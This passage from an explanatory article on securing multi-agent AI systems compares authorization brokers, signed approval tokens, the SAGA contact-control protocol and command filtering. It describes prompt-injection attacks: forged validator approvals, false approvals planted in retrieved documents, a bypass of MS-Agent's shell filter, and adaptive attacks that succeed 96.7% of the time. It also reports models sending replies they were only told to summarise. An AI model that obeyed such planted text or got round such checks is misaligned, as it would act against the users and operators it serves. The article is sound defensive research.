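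Dantuluri and Sundi's comparison of existing software is more informative. They ran the attacks on LangGraph with a script in place of the language model, inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed the MCP specification. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in confinement and met none of the requirements. MCP had partial confinement, mainly because each of its tokens works with only one server, so a thief can't use it on another. But it has no rule that narrows permissions when one agent delegates to another.

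None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite an independent audit of LangGraph, which similarly found that by default it can restrict which tools an agent may call but does not check the values in each call. In the office assistant, this would mean checking that the payment agent may make payments but not whose account the money goes to.

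Even when a protocol supports authentication, developers may not use it well. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. The researchers who ran the survey also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for granting access, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### Tests of the broker by its builders

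Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python. It blocked all four threats and resisted 11 direct attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction from a token or using one derived from a revoked token. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

That last result is weaker than it sounds because the forgeries were random or randomly altered, and a random guess at a cryptographic signature practically never succeeds. The test could reveal a programming error that let malformed tokens through, but a capable attacker would try to bypass the signature rather than guess it.

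The researchers also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took over a sub-agent. With a shared bearer token, the attacker could take all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. With the broker, the attacker could take an average of 1.5 actions, only those the sub-agent's task required. This confirms that the broker enforces its own rule. The size of the reduction is less informative because, as the researchers acknowledge, it depends on how many actions they put in the environment.

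Tests by a system's builders can show that the code handles the attacks they thought of as intended, but they are weaker evidence about attacks the builders overlooked. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't released the code, so outsiders can't try to break it. They also did not test the broker with a live model or connect it to any of the frameworks. Connecting it would require translating real tool calls into permissions without leaving gaps. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

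In one of their own tests, an attacker who could pass as the payment agent's program could use a token stolen from it. The broker therefore needs to reliably verify which program is calling, a check that FIPA's standard left out.

A broker adds too little delay to justify leaving it out. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, while a language model usually takes at least hundreds of milliseconds to respond.

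### An approval is not a permission

Safin and colleagues tested similar protections with a live model, Gemma 4, in a pipeline of four agents. A Researcher retrieves documents, a Validator decides whether to approve a task, and an Executor carries it out. The fourth agent, a Supervisor written in ordinary code, runs the others in a fixed order.

The Executor requires a signed token valid for one task and one use. It also checks the action against a separate policy. The tools worked in a sandbox on a database of 1,000 email headers, so the researchers could see whether an attack had changed any data or files. They ran 60 tasks, 24 unsafe and 36 legitimate, three times each.

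The first attack replaced the Validator with a program that forged approvals and had the key for signing tokens. Every unsafe task went ahead without the protections, but adding them blocked all of these tasks and still let the Executor complete every legitimate one.

The researchers then tested the two protections separately. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe task, while the token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign a valid one. Signatures should help against an attacker who lacks the key, but they did not test this.

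The second attack planted a false approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. No unsafe task went ahead, even without the token and policy checks, because the Validator's model became suspicious. However, it also blocked many legitimate tasks:

| Protections in use | Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Neither token nor policy check | 59.3% |
| Token and policy check | 49.1% |
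| Token, policy check and Observer | 7.4% |

The token and policy check could not have caused the blocking, since they act only after the Validator approves a task. The first two figures differ because the Validator's decisions varied between runs. The Observer is an extra call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the document. It made the Validator less likely to reject tasks in general, and the Validator then approved three unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped all three.

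The policy in the main experiment copied the researchers' own labels of which tasks were safe, so it could not misclassify a task. When the researchers repeated the attacks with a handwritten list of permitted actions, again no unsafe task went ahead. But the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, whereas a company has to write its policy before it knows what employees will ask for. The false approval was also easy to spot, so the Observer might fail to detect a subtler one.

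### Controlling who can contact an agent

A broker controls what agents can do with tools. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes an architecture that controls which agents can contact one another, including agents that belong to different people.

In SAGA, each user registers agents with a central service, the Provider, and writes a contact policy for each one. For example, a policy could let any calendar agent from a particular company contact the user's agent, with a budget of ten one-time keys. A caller that satisfies the policy gets one of these keys from the Provider. The receiving agent uses the key to create a token that works only for that caller, expires at a set time and allows a limited number of requests. The two agents communicate directly until the token runs out.

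The limit on requests is a compromise between speed and safety. For *m* requests, the added delay is:

delay = (*r* + *c*) × ⌈*m* / *q*⌉

In this formula, *r* is the round-trip time to the Provider, *c* is the time for the cryptography (about 7 milliseconds), *q* is the number of requests each token allows, and the brackets mean rounding up. Raising *q* from 10 to 50 reduces the tokens needed for a hundred requests from ten to two, but a compromised agent could then make up to 50 requests before it had to ask the Provider for another key. With ten requests per token, SAGA added less than 0.6% to the running time in tests on scheduling meetings, filing expenses and writing a blog post.

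Syros and colleagues tried eight attacks on SAGA. It blocked seven outright, including attempts to use an expired token or one issued to a different agent. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long the agent stayed in contact and how many requests it made. Syros and colleagues later used formal verification tools to prove that the protocol authenticates agents and keeps their communication secret.

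These are stronger guarantees about access than a signed agent card gives, but SAGA's tokens don't list what the caller may ask for. Defending against prompt injection is also not one of SAGA's stated goals. In Unit 42's demonstration, a SAGA token's limit could have shortened the conversation between the research and finance assistants, but it would not have stopped a share purchase made before the limit was reached.

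SAGA also depends on an honest Provider. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom helped design SAGA, showed that an attacker who took over parts of it could ignore a user's order to shut off a dangerous agent, register people without checking their identity, or let forbidden agents make contact.

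The strongest repair requires several servers to agree on each decision, so that a few compromised servers cannot control the outcome. This cut throughput for the most common requests to about 1% of the original. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of the original throughput, and having users' agents send the Provider test requests kept about 85%, but these methods mostly detect misconduct after it has begun. A company that introduces a broker faces the same risk, because an attacker who controls the broker can authorize anything.

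### Filtering commands and confining them

MS-Agent, an open-source framework, gives agents a tool that runs operating system commands. In *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (March 2026), the CERT Coordination Center warned that an attacker could use this tool by planting text in material an agent reads, such as a document it has to summarise.

MS-Agent compared each command with a list of forbidden patterns. According to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in MS-Agent AI Framework Can Allow Full System Compromise*, it had six layers of checks, but the security researcher Itamar Yochpaz found ways past them, including running malicious code through a program that the filter trusted and sending data out through a permitted network tool. An attacker's commands ran with all the permissions of the MS-Agent process, which could include access to passwords and other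 secrets.

A filter of this kind has to recognise every dangerous command, and an attacker can write the same command in many ways. Confinement limits what a command can do, even if nothing recognises it as dangerous. Suppose the office assistant's file agent runs in a sandbox that contains copies of three invoices and has no network connection. A malicious command could damage the copies or falsify the agent's report, but it could not reach the payment system or send the invoices to anyone.

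The CERT Coordination Center recommends sandboxing, least privilege and a list of permitted commands instead of a list of forbidden ones. However, if the permitted commands include a general-purpose program such as Python, an attacker can run almost anything through it. Designers should therefore permit specific operations, such as "convert this invoice to text".

The developers did not respond to the CERT Coordination Center, but Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting ms-agent package* (2026) now recommends upgrading to version 1.6.0. In *MS-Agent Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Agents* (Underhill, 2026), Ken Johnson, chief technology officer of DryRun Security, said the real problem was architectural. Johnson is right that a better filter would block only the known ways past the old one. The design fault is letting an agent that reads outsiders' text run any command the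 filter fails to recognise.

### Where permission checks fall short

A permitted action can still do harm. The payment agent may have a valid token for invoice 318 even though the paper never arrived. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can stop a confused deputy only when the unintended action is outside what the deputy's token allows. Laws and colleagues, who studied agents that pass tasks along without a leader, point out that limiting an agent's authority doesn't establish that it does its work faithfully. Still, a narrow token limits the loss to one invoice, and the log shows who authorized it.

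Policies are also hard to write when nobody knows what a task will require. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. A rule that ignores all such statements blocks genuine refunds, but one that accepts them lets an attacker make up an approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests.

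The argument applies when the agent has no independent way to check the claim. A company can often provide one, such as the approval records that the office assistant checks before paying an invoice. This is harder for claims that nobody records. An email might ask the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday, and the company may have no record to check this against.

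*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review, also found that current defences struggle to distinguish an agent properly adapting to what it finds from one that an attacker has misled. The review found that they have difficulty being secure, useful and fast at the same time.

Designers could start an agent with few permissions and let it ask for more when a task unexpectedly requires them. But a person who has to grant each request may soon approve them without reading them. A broker can reduce the number of requests by issuing routine permissions automatically and asking for approval once per task instead of once per action. For invoice 318, the employee's original request could serve as approval, and the broker would need to ask again only if the amount exceeded the purchase order. This works less well for research or programming, where unexpected steps are common.

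### Improving the model or changing the architecture

One argument for concentrating on better models is that fixed rules can't cover every case. Someone has to judge whether an unusual request makes sense, and a capable model can weigh details that no policy mentions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian want developers to train models to judge whether an action fits its context, such as who is asking and under what authority. A better model also helps every company that uses it, including those that would never write a careful policy.

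Defenses against prompt injection have improved quickly. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports that, without added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's browser agents succeeded in 50.7% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% with Claude Opus 4.8. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. If this continues, some companies may spend more on maintaining permission policies than they would lose to the attacks those policies prevent, at least where a mistake would do little harm.

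But a low success rate for known attacks can be misleading. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant that resisted over 99% of a fixed set of attacks. When they used a program that kept revising its attacks to make the forbidden action look appropriate, 96.7% succeeded. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, but if those were independent samples of the attacks it will face, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

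Safety training can also make a model's judgement worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told models only to summarise emails, some of which falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. Llama 3.3 sent a reply to 54.0% of those emails. A version that developers had trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88.2%. Resistance to one kind of attack may therefore not carry over to another, although these are not leading models and we can't infer from the figures how Opus 5 would behave.

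The strongest argument for changing the architecture is that a correctly enforced limit holds whatever the attacker writes. The broker does not need to recognise a new trick to refuse a payment to the wrong account. A company can also replace its model with a cheaper one without weakening that limit. In Safin and colleagues' first attack, for example, the attacker completely controlled the Validator, but no unsafe task went ahead.

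This is the better argument for payments and other actions that are hard to undo, but it is much weaker when an agent only gives advice. A permission check can stop the office assistant from paying a dishonest supplier, but if the assistant recommends that supplier to an employee, only better judgement by the model or the employee will help.

Better models could also make strict permissions less inconvenient. In Safin and colleagues' second attack, about half of the legitimate tasks failed because the Validator could not distinguish them from unsafe ones. A more capable model might have approved those legitimate tasks under the same policy.
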